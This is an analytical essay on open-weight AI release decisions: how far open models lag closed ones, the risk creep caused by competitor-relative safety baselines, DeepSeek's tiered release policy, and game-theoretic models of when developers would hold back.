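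The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* finds that it is almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, although the outside companies that host open-weight models for private tests may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

All these estimates of the lag are shorter than the average waits of more than a year in Commey's baseline. But the lag ends when somebody publishes a comparable model, while an attacker's wait continues until the attacker can use it.

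Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 shows that a rival's model may be only a partial substitute for a withheld one. On AISI's short tasks, it performed about as well as models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released in February without publishing the weights. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, which the leading companies had built since February.

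A substitute can also be more dangerous in some respects than the model it replaces. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it resembled. If a developer withholds an expensive model, more attackers may be able to afford a rival's version.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier. Moonshot offered hosted access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Just before the weights came out, Free Systems' *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem* judged the model nearly as powerful as Anthropic's Fable on a range of coding tasks, but without Fable's guardrails. The US government had made Anthropic and OpenAI clear several hurdles before releasing their models, and Moonshot faced none of them. Free Systems thought open-weight models might make American precautions pointless, or China might become more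 cautious once models were truly dangerous.

Kimi K3 was not a complete substitute either. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026), summarising a study by the analyst firm RedMonk, puts it level with Claude Opus 4.8 on one widely used index, but below Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so neither a small criminal gang nor a small hospital is likely to run it privately.

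Kimi K3 also might not have appeared without the American models. @IT reports that less than a week after Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission. If Moonshot did this, its model depended partly on the hosted access that American companies sold, so those companies can't assume it would have appeared anyway. Withholding the weights would not have prevented distillation, which needs only a model's answers. But the accusations come from a government with its own interest in the matter, and they don't establish how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3.

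The measured lags also concern closed models, while a developer about to publish the best open-weight model needs to know how soon another open-weight model would match it. Moonshot published the weights of its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. On 3 December, 29 days later, the model still had the highest score of any open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, with 337 points. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had come out two days earlier and scored 323.

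## What happens when each release is judged against the models already out?

Many developers' safety rules now include comparisons with other companies' models. The developers judge how much danger a new model adds to what people can already get, rather than how dangerous it is on its own. This is often sensible for a single release, but every release in a long series can pass the test while the series as a whole raises the risk a great deal.

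### What the comparison is good for

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argues for this approach. It covers only deliberate misuse, and compares open models with what people could already do using closed models or older technologies, such as web search. In its framework, an assessor identifies a threat, asks how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and only then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. The assessor also considers how easily people could defend against the new risk, and states any assumptions.

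Suppose that 31% of novices can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure with a certain model, and 30% of similar novices can do it with a search engine. The model has added only one percentage point, and blaming it for all 31 would count help that the search engine already gave. Measuring the difference requires a comparison group, so both sides of the debate have to produce evidence. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed this marginal risk. They thought this partly explained the heated debate, since researchers had been studying different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

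A finding of low marginal risk can go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated automated searches for software flaws as low-risk because people had long experience with earlier tools. They also expected the risks to change as models and defences changed. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on Firefox.

The result also depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines, including what people can do without AI, the models available in some past year, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. Comparisons are attractive because catastrophes are rare, which makes it very hard to estimate a model's total risk directly. Other industries also use comparisons. For example, European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing one. But AI companies are unusual in using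 their competitors as the baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### Twenty-five small steps

If the baseline is the strongest open-weight model, it moves whenever somebody publishes a stronger one. Suppose that the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack starts at zero, and that attackers always use the best model they can download. Under a seemingly cautious rule, a developer may publish a model only if it raises that chance by no more than two percentage points over the strongest open-weight model already out. The first release takes the chance from 0% to 2%, the next takes it to 4%, and so on. After 25 releases it is

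25 × 2 = 50%

Every developer followed the rule and reported its increase honestly. But if a company had tried to publish the twenty-fifth model at the start, the same test would have shown an increase of 50 points, and the model would have failed badly. The rule limits how much each release can add but not the total increase across releases. Even a single company can publish a model ten points above the baseline by publishing four weaker versions first.

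The exact total depends on the assumptions. If each model instead carried an independent 2% chance of an attack, the chance of at least one attack from 25 models would be about 40%. The total would also be lower if defenders had time to adapt. For example, if they cut the risk by one point after each release, 25 points would remain.

The mistake is to treat a two-point increase in risk as too small to count. The subtraction is correct, because the marginal risks of models released one after another add up to exactly the total, unlike when ten developers publish at once. Suppose an attack would do 500 units of harm, so that two points amount to 10 units of expected harm, and each release brings 6 units of benefit. Anyone who weighed the benefit against the harm would reject every one of the 25 releases. Under the two-point rule they all pass, and together they add 250 units of expected harm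 for 150 of benefit. If each had brought 12 units of benefit, the series would have been worth the risk.

Weighing a release's harms against its benefits is therefore much safer than asking whether an increase is small. But a developer could still make a mistake by considering only its own model. If other companies follow the two-point rule, a release at 2% lets a rival publish at 4%, which the rule would have forbidden before. The harm from the rival's release is then partly a consequence of the first release.

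Developers may not notice an increase of two percentage points. If 30% of people succeed at a dangerous task with the old model and 32% with the new one, a trial would need more than 8,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. A trial with 50 people in each group will probably show "no significant difference", and so may similar trials of the next 24 releases. Comparing the latest model with what was available before the first release would easily reveal the total increase.

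The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar trap in 1990, in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel the same to him. Each week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back. Every step seems worth taking, since he gets the money and feels no worse. Eventually he is in such pain that he would gladly return his fortune to be back at zero.

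Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will still look attractive when he gets there. He can choose sensibly because he is allowed to try distant settings before deciding. Developers can't try out a world with 25 more models and then go back. They can't undo a release either, and most of the harm falls on other people while the developers keep the money.

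Bengio and colleagues also warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that small marginal risks can compound over successive releases. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this problem "risk creep".

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared it with a fixed threshold and with other companies' models. Wallace and colleagues tested the most dangerous version they could make, using what they called *malicious fine-tuning*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat, gave the model a web browser, and trained it by rewarding successful attempts. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a specially prepared system to find hidden text.

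Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" in both areas. High is the capability level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. The comparison with other open-weight models was less clear because of the possible small gain in biology mentioned earlier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

Testing the worst version an attacker could make was an improvement on testing the model as shipped. But over a series of releases, a fixed threshold would hold up better than a comparison with the best open-weight model. Each of 25 models in a row could go slightly beyond the best open-weight model at the time without advancing substantially on it, while a fixed threshold would eventually stop the series. Once published, gpt-oss itself became one of the models that the next developer could use for comparison.

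### Clauses about competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which are documents setting out which AI capabilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists capability thresholds among the common elements of twelve such policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company that crosses one of its thresholds is supposed to add new protections. But Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies also took competitors' models into account, explicitly or by implication. The wording at that time came to this:

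| Company and date of policy | How competitors' models could matter |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent ones. It would then press for US regulation. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model of high or critical capability without comparable ones, provided this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. |
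| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It could adjust its security if its model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reached the "critical" level only if a given attack would not happen without that particular model. |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considered how much a model added to available tools, including open-weight models. |
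| Amazon, February 2025 | It considered how much a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

Companies revise these clauses often. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. It broadened the clause in October 2024. OpenAI had no such clause before April 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September.

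Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning in any detail. Anthropic argued that if a competitor had already passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, lowering its own safeguards would add only a "small" amount of risk. OpenAI argued that such a competitor would limit how much OpenAI could reduce the risk by being careful. Both are versions of the replaceability argument, except that the other model is already out. OpenAI also promised to announce any change publicly and to remain more protective than the competitor. Safeguards also cost money and can put a company at a disadvantage, though Williams and colleagues note that none of the frameworks gives this as a reason.

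Taken literally, Meta's criterion has an odd consequence when two companies each publish a model that would be enough for the same attack. Neither model is "critical", because the attack would still happen with the other one, just as neither gunman in Parfit's example made his victim worse off. It is unclear how Meta applied the criterion in practice.

To use an exception like OpenAI's properly, a company has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as it seems, that the model's safeguards are weaker than the company's own, and that relaxing those of the company would not meaningfully increase the total risk. This is difficult when even a developer's own model is hard to assess. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. A company under commercial pressure also has an incentive to overestimate a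 rival's capability and underestimate its safeguards, because both mistakes make it easier to justify weakening the company's own safeguards.

An open-weight rival is easier to judge in one respect, because anyone can download the model and test it, as OpenAI did with the models it compared with gpt-oss. The downloaded model also has no hidden filter that testers would need to discover.

Williams and colleagues think standards could erode suddenly or gradually. Suppose nine companies have strong safeguards but reserve the right to relax them if someone releases a comparable model with weaker ones. When a tenth company does so, all nine can relax their safeguards in the same month without breaking their own rules. Standards can also slip gradually, as in the two-point calculation, if every company judges each small increase in risk acceptable.

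DeepSeek's release of V3.2 shows how the argument for relaxing safety standards might start. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim noted that the company's documentation for the model mentioned no safety tests before release. He thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them. But he worried that the apparent lack of testing would strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners too. They could argue that if dangerous models were going to exist anyway, they might as well release another.

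A company could easily find a less careful competitor to compare itself with. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models, had published safety test results. This doesn't mean that the rest were dangerous or untested.

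### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek set out its own rules on 3 December 2026, in a twelve-page summary of its risk-management policy. The document had disappeared from its website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) that quoted copies other people had saved. DeepSeek may therefore no longer stand by every detail.

The policy places a model in one of three tiers, separately for each of the four risk areas described earlier. DeepSeek must test any model it wants to publish without the filters it uses on its own service, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. The tiers work like this:

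| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis, committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red line |

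A *red line* here is a level of risk that a developer should not accept. DeepSeek took its five red lines, which span the four areas, from a framework by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Each depends on where people use the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which capability would make it possible. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied an earlier version of the framework that also had "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings. DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage.

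Inc. Russia reports that if a model fails, DeepSeek can delay it, replace it with another version or restrict some of its capabilities. It might also withhold the weights but offer the model through its own website, because it assesses hosted access separately. For an L2 model, it considers publishing in stages.

DeepSeek still makes these decisions itself. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the publication of any L2 or L3 weights. Its members come from DeepSeek's management and from teams such as safety, legal and product, and it can invite outside experts when necessary. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep their own promises, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of a version of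 its V4-Pro model from Concordia AI, which published the results in November. But DeepSeek paid for the assessment, and Concordia is one of the organisations behind the red lines.

### Which tiers let the risk climb?

Only the red lines in this policy stay fixed. The boundary between L1 and L2 moves whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, and the boundary between L2 and L3 moves with the frontier. A model can therefore drop into a lower tier without becoming any safer.

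Suppose we could measure hacking ability on a 100-point scale. The strongest open-weight model is at 60, the frontier is at 70 and the red line is at 80. DeepSeek has a model at 72 and considers ten points a sufficient margin. The model is in L3 and only eight points below the red line, so DeepSeek must withhold it. Six months later, other companies have pushed the frontier to 78. The same model is now in L2, where it still needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval but no longer needs a documented ten-point margin. If the committee approves and DeepSeek publishes the model, the strongest open-weight model will be at 72, and any later DeepSeek model at 71 will be in L1.

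L2 therefore allows the risk to rise in steps, though only up to the red line if the committee takes its analysis seriously. The margin required in L3 stops the rise earlier but applies only to models that have caught up with the frontier. Since open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, DeepSeek may rarely have to meet the strictest condition.

L1 has a different weakness. Suppose a less careful rival publishes a model at 85. A DeepSeek model at 82 is now weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so it needs only a routine assessment even though it is above the red line. DeepSeek might still withhold it, because the company has also said that it won't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. That depends on whether the assessors judge the risk by a fixed standard or by what the rival's model already makes possible.

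If every developer followed DeepSeek's policy honestly and drew its red lines in the same place, nobody would be the first to publish an open-weight model above 80, so L1 could not lead anyone past 80. With even one exception, the least careful developer decides how far L1 reaches. The policy also doesn't limit the number of models, so harms that grow with each release, such as sexual images of real people, could increase even if everyone followed it.

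### Fixed baselines, ceilings and budgets

An obvious remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. Regulators could compare every new model with what was available at the end of 2023, for example. They could instead set an *absolute ceiling*, a level of risk that no model may exceed, however much risk existed before its release. They could also set a *shared risk budget* for all open-weight models together and refuse any release that would take the total over it.

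To compare these remedies, suppose the risk was zero on the baseline date and each remedy has a limit of 20 percentage points. In the middle column below, 25 developers publish in turn, attackers always use the best model, and each model is two points more dangerous than the one before. In the right-hand column, the models are equally dangerous, but each harms different people, so each adds two points.

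| Rule | Each model is more dangerous than the last | Each model harms different people |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points above the strongest open-weight model | 25 pass, total 50 | 25 pass, total 50 |
| Each model at most 20 points above a fixed baseline | 10 pass, total 20 | 25 pass, total 50 |
| Each model under an absolute ceiling of 20 | 10 pass, total 20 | 25 pass, total 50 |
| All models together within a budget of 20 | 10 pass, total 20 | 10 pass, total 20 |

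A fixed baseline and a ceiling both stop models from becoming ever more dangerous, but neither prevents many small separate harms from adding up. The two rules give the same results here only because the starting risk was zero. With a starting risk of 15 points, the fixed baseline would have allowed a total of 35, while the ceiling would still have allowed 20.

Comparing a model with a fixed baseline is easier than estimating its total risk. But the comparison gets less informative every year, because assessors would eventually be attributing to new models help that people can already get from dozens of old ones. If a rival has already published a model far above the limit, the rule would also forbid equally capable models that add benefits and no harm. A ceiling would forbid them too, and it requires somebody to decide how much risk is too much, which is why DeepSeek had to fall back on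 expert judgement.

A shared budget avoids more of these problems because it counts the harm of all the models together. It would allow any number of models that add no harm, and it could grow as defences improve. But it is hard to decide who may use it. If shares go to whoever publishes first, developers have a reason to rush. If ten releases fit within the budget and 25 developers want to publish, it would be best to choose the ten with the most benefit per unit of risk, but every applicant will exaggerate its benefits and play down its risks. Someone would also have to track how much of the budget has been used, and companies in rival countries would have to accept the result.

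Developers are far from any such arrangement. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a company should publish an advanced model's weights. They propose tiers based on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or commercial pressure. These tiers would be closer to a ceiling than to a comparison with rivals.

The standard reply is that a ceiling binds only those who adopt it. If DeepSeek stays below its red line and a competitor publishes a model far above it, attackers will use the competitor's model. DeepSeek then loses customers, the public loses the benefits of its model, and nobody is safer. Companies wrote competitor clauses to avoid this position.

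A developer has a reason to abandon its risk ceiling only after someone else has broken it, and even then the reason justifies less than companies might like. A developer could promise to stay under its ceiling unless a rival publishes a more dangerous model, and then to publish only models weaker than the rival's in every way that matters to attackers. If attackers care only about the best model, a developer that keeps this promise never raises the risk above its own ceiling, whatever its rivals do. It also loses less business than it would by refusing to publish at all. But many rivals' models would be cheaper to run or easier to modify than the model they copied, so the developer would have to test for more than capability. It would also need to keep the original ceiling for harms that grow with the number of users or models.

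## When would developers hold back if they could trust the others to?

A developer that promises to stay under its ceiling as long as its rivals do has to guess what they will do. How it should act on that guess depends on whether, if they all held back, it would rather join them or be the only one with a model to download. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, these two preferences create different games.

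### One number separates the two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally dangerous models and must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to publish the weights. The table gives both developers' scores for each outcome, with A's first. A developer's score reflects everything it cares about, which may include profit, reputation and public safety.

| | B withholds | B releases |
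|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B withholds, A does better by withholding too, perhaps because the extra customers wouldn't make up for the damage its model would do. If B releases, A does better by releasing, because withholding would lose customers and protect nobody. This is an *assurance game*, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others will and to defect if they won't. The economist Amartya Sen described the problem in a 1967 paper about saving for future generations. It is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare.

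The game has two stable outcomes. If both withhold, neither gains by changing its mind alone, and the same is true if both release. Which one they reach depends on trust. Let *q* be the chance, in A's opinion, that B withholds. A's average scores are then

withholding: 4*q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = 4*q*

releasing: 3*q* + 2 × (1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

Withholding is better when 4*q* is more than 2 + *q*, which means *q*, the probability that the rival holds back, must be above two-thirds. A developer that prefers mutual restraint should therefore still publish if it thinks its rival is only 60% likely to hold back.

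If the lone releaser's score rises from 3 to 5 because being the only company with a downloadable model has become more profitable, releasing scores 5*q* + 2 × (1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*. This is more than 4*q*, the score for withholding, whatever the value of *q*. A does better by releasing even if it is certain that B will withhold. The same is true for B, so both release and score 2, although both would have scored 4 by withholding. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

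One game becomes the other when the lone releaser's score reaches 4, but the trust A needs rises steeply before that. At 3.5, A has to be more than 80% sure that B will withhold. A needs less trust if a lone withholder scores higher. If that score is 1 instead of 0 in the first table, perhaps because the withholder can still sell hosted access, A needs to be only 50% sure.

With ten developers, trust is much harder to come by. Keep the original scores, but suppose that attackers need only one model, so a single release spoils everyone's restraint. A developer that withholds gets 4 if all nine others do the same and 0 otherwise, while one that releases gets 3 or 2. The chance that *all nine* withhold must still be above two-thirds. If they decide independently and each withholds with probability *q*, this requires

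*q*⁹ > 2/3, so *q* > (2/3)^(1/9) ≈ 0.956

For withholding to be the better choice, each of the nine others must be about 95.6% likely to withhold. If each is 90% likely, the chance that all nine hold back is only 39%, and withholding scores 1.55 on average, compared with 2.39 for releasing. All ten developers could therefore prefer mutual restraint and consider each of the others 90% reliable, but still release their models.

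Whether the nine decide independently matters a great deal. If they would all copy a market leader or obey the same law, they would all make the same choice, and 67% is enough again. But a developer must also consider whether its rivals trust one another. B may intend to withhold, yet publish because it suspects that C is wavering.

### Two experiments with a shared threshold

Economists and biologists have had people play games of this kind for real money. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the total reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost what they had left with a probability they knew in advance, which was 90% for ten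 of the groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the rest.

A player who paid a fair share of €2 a round would finish with €20 if the group reached its target. If nobody paid anything, each player could expect to keep €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Groups therefore had a strong common interest in reaching the target only at 90%. Five of the ten groups at that risk succeeded, and the other five narrowly missed even though everybody stood to lose nearly everything. One group reached the target at 50%. None did at 10%, where players were better off keeping their money.

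In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) asked whether it matters that people know where the threshold is. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

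In some groups, the students knew they needed 150 chips. In others, they knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, and the spin of a wheel determined it after they had contributed.

| Average per group | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Target proposed | 152 chips | 166 chips |
| Total pledged | 147 chips | 158 chips |
| Total contributed | 151 chips | 77 chips |
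| Groups that avoided the loss | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The students in the second column promised more but gave about half as much. The incentives explain why. With a threshold of 150, they are in an assurance game, because if nine students contribute 15 chips each, the tenth can save €6 by contributing nothing but will lose €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the uncertainty turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Each chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Including the payment each student receives for the chip, it is worth €0.20 to each and €2 to all ten together. An expensive chip costs €1, so the group should buy all 200 chips, but no student gains by paying for an expensive one.

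Uncertainty about the *size* of the loss had no such effect. When the students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it.

### What this means for an unknown danger level

Nobody knows how capable an open-weight model must be to lead to a disaster. On the 100-point scale used earlier, a disaster does 10,000 units of harm. Suppose a developer bears 1% of any harm and would earn 2 units from a release that raises open capability from 60 to 61. If everyone knows that disaster strikes at 61, the developer would bear 100 units of harm from the release, so it holds back. If the danger level could be anywhere on the scale, the expected harm from the same release is 100 units, of which the developer bears 1. It therefore publishes, and each of its rivals would do the same in turn.

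On this reasoning, research that narrows down the danger level would do more to help developers cooperate than further warnings about how terrible the disaster would be. The research might not have to remove all the uncertainty. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation depends sharply on whether uncertainty is above or below a dividing line, so a modest improvement in testing could greatly increase cooperation if it brought uncertainty below that line. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

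Agreeing on a red line would give developers a target, like the 150 chips, but not the same reason to respect it. The students held back from cheating because they faced a real loss at that exact number. In such cases, as Barrett puts it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement". A line that experts choose has no such force, because everyone knows that a model one point above it is only slightly more dangerous than a model one point below.

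In one respect, the experiments also make restraint by AI developers look easier than it is. Students could buy extra chips to make up for somebody who gave too few, whereas under the maximum rule careful developers can't make up for a careless one. Even among the students, each of the two failures in groups that knew the threshold happened because one member contributed far less than promised.

The experiments are decent evidence about which way the incentives push, but I would not expect eight out of ten groups of AI companies to succeed just because the students did. The students played once, for the price of a meal or two, with equal resources and equal losses. AI companies differ in size, meet again with every new generation of models and answer to investors. They can also sign contracts and hire experts to check a rival's claims. Some of these differences make cooperation easier, but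 a developer bears only part of the harm from its model, whereas each student suffered a full share of the loss.

### Which game are AI companies playing?

Public statements are weak evidence, because a company has the same reason to sound cooperative in both games. In the original table, a developer that plans to release scores 3 if its rival withholds and 2 if its rival releases, so it gains by persuading the rival that it will withhold its own model. Knowing how a company would act if it were sure of everybody else would settle the matter, but companies rarely disclose this.

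In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The news sites Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This fits an assurance game, in which a company would pause if the others did but not alone. It fits a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because in that game a company would keep going whether or not the others paused.

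In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a way out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The essay shares its slogan with an open letter that it links to. It has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever others did.
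2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for pacing and promised to match the first step, while Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. One would expect a developer in an assurance game to match a rival's commitment, but letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product.

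Amodei returned to the subject in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. thezvi wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered, and suspects that the answer is no. The question matters because better assurance that others would pause too could change what Anthropic does only if the answer is yes.

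At least one developer may also be willing to hold back even if others do not. According to Business Today, which cites a report by Axios, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, and may hold back releases even at commercial cost.

Nearly all of this concerns training models or releasing hosted ones, not publishing weights. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its leading models, so a promise to train more slowly is little evidence of what it would do in the ten developers' position. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that the September essay doesn't mention open-source models. The developers whose choices matter most here are companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which use open weights to win users.

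Their scores may be different from Anthropic's. Suppose A is in the original table but B would score 5 by releasing alone. B will release regardless of what A does, and A, knowing this, will release too. One developer in a prisoner's dilemma is enough to stop a rival in an assurance game from holding back. Other developers may think the world is better off if everyone releases than if no one does, as the signatories of July's industry letter seem to. They face no dilemma, so only evidence about the harm, not trust in other developers, could make them hold back.

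### The United States and China

Governments face a version of the same game. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader and a laggard race to build powerful AI. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and whether the prize exists. One of the model's four "worlds", Trust, is an assurance game in which both sides prefer to pause but each fears pausing alone. In the other three, both race (Preemption), both pause (Safe Harmony), or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up (Subversion).

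The newspaper thinks Amodei's essay assumes Subversion, because he wants the United States to slow down while export controls keep China from catching up. In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't make it more afraid. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Believing this raises the score for defecting alone, as the change from 3 to 5 did. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

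Axios reported that later in September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The students' pledges suggest that talking helps when both sides already want to cooperate and know what they have to do, but helps very little otherwise.

A leader that slows down alone may lose less than it fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it. In the table, the lone withholder would then score more than 0 and would need less trust to hold back. ChinaTalk distinguishes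 such delays from pacing, because a company that delays a release can keep training at full speed.

### What could supply the assurance?

Verification is the most obvious way for developers to trust each other to hold back, and it works differently for training and for weights. The New Indian Express compares limits on training with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which other countries couldn't detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a model's successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Amodei's evaluators are supposed to solve this by working inside the company, much as bank supervisors do. But thezvi reports that the companies haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

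Publishing weights is more like a nuclear test in the atmosphere, since anyone can see it, but seeing it doesn't help much. A country that catches another cheating on a missile treaty can respond before the other launches any missiles. By the time a developer's rivals notice its weights on Hugging Face, thousands of people may have copies. Developers therefore need assurance beforehand, either from evidence that a company won't publish or from a penalty large enough to deter it.

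The prospect of future rounds can act as a penalty. Suppose two developers in the prisoner's dilemma above play again with each new generation of models, and each withholds until the other publishes, after which both always publish. Cheating gains 1 point now (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 points in every later round (2 instead of 4). If the chance of another round is always *d*, the expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*), and holding back pays when

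2 × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, so *d* ≥ 1/3

However, the retaliation consists of publishing more dangerous models, so it mostly harms the public. If the first breach causes the disaster, retaliation comes too late to prevent it.

A conditional pledge removes the fear of being the only one to hold back. Treaties often do this with a *minimum-participation clause*, under which nobody has any obligations until enough parties have joined. Suppose that a pact to withhold takes effect only if all ten developers sign. In both games, a developer that signs scores 4 if all the others sign too. If any of them refuses, it is still free to publish and scores 2, so it loses nothing by signing. Once the pact takes effect, everyone in an assurance game wants to keep it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer could score 5 by breaking it, so someone has to enforce it.

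The clause also lets any one developer block the pact. Lowering the minimum to seven would prevent this. Seven would be enough under the threshold rule, but under the maximum rule the other three would also have to hold back. The competitor clauses in company safety policies resemble conditional pledges in reverse, since they specify when a company may stop being careful.

Law can change the scores directly. In the prisoner's dilemma, let a fine reduce the score for releasing by *f*. Withholding is now better when

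4*q* > 2 + 3*q* − *f*, so *q* > 2 − *f*

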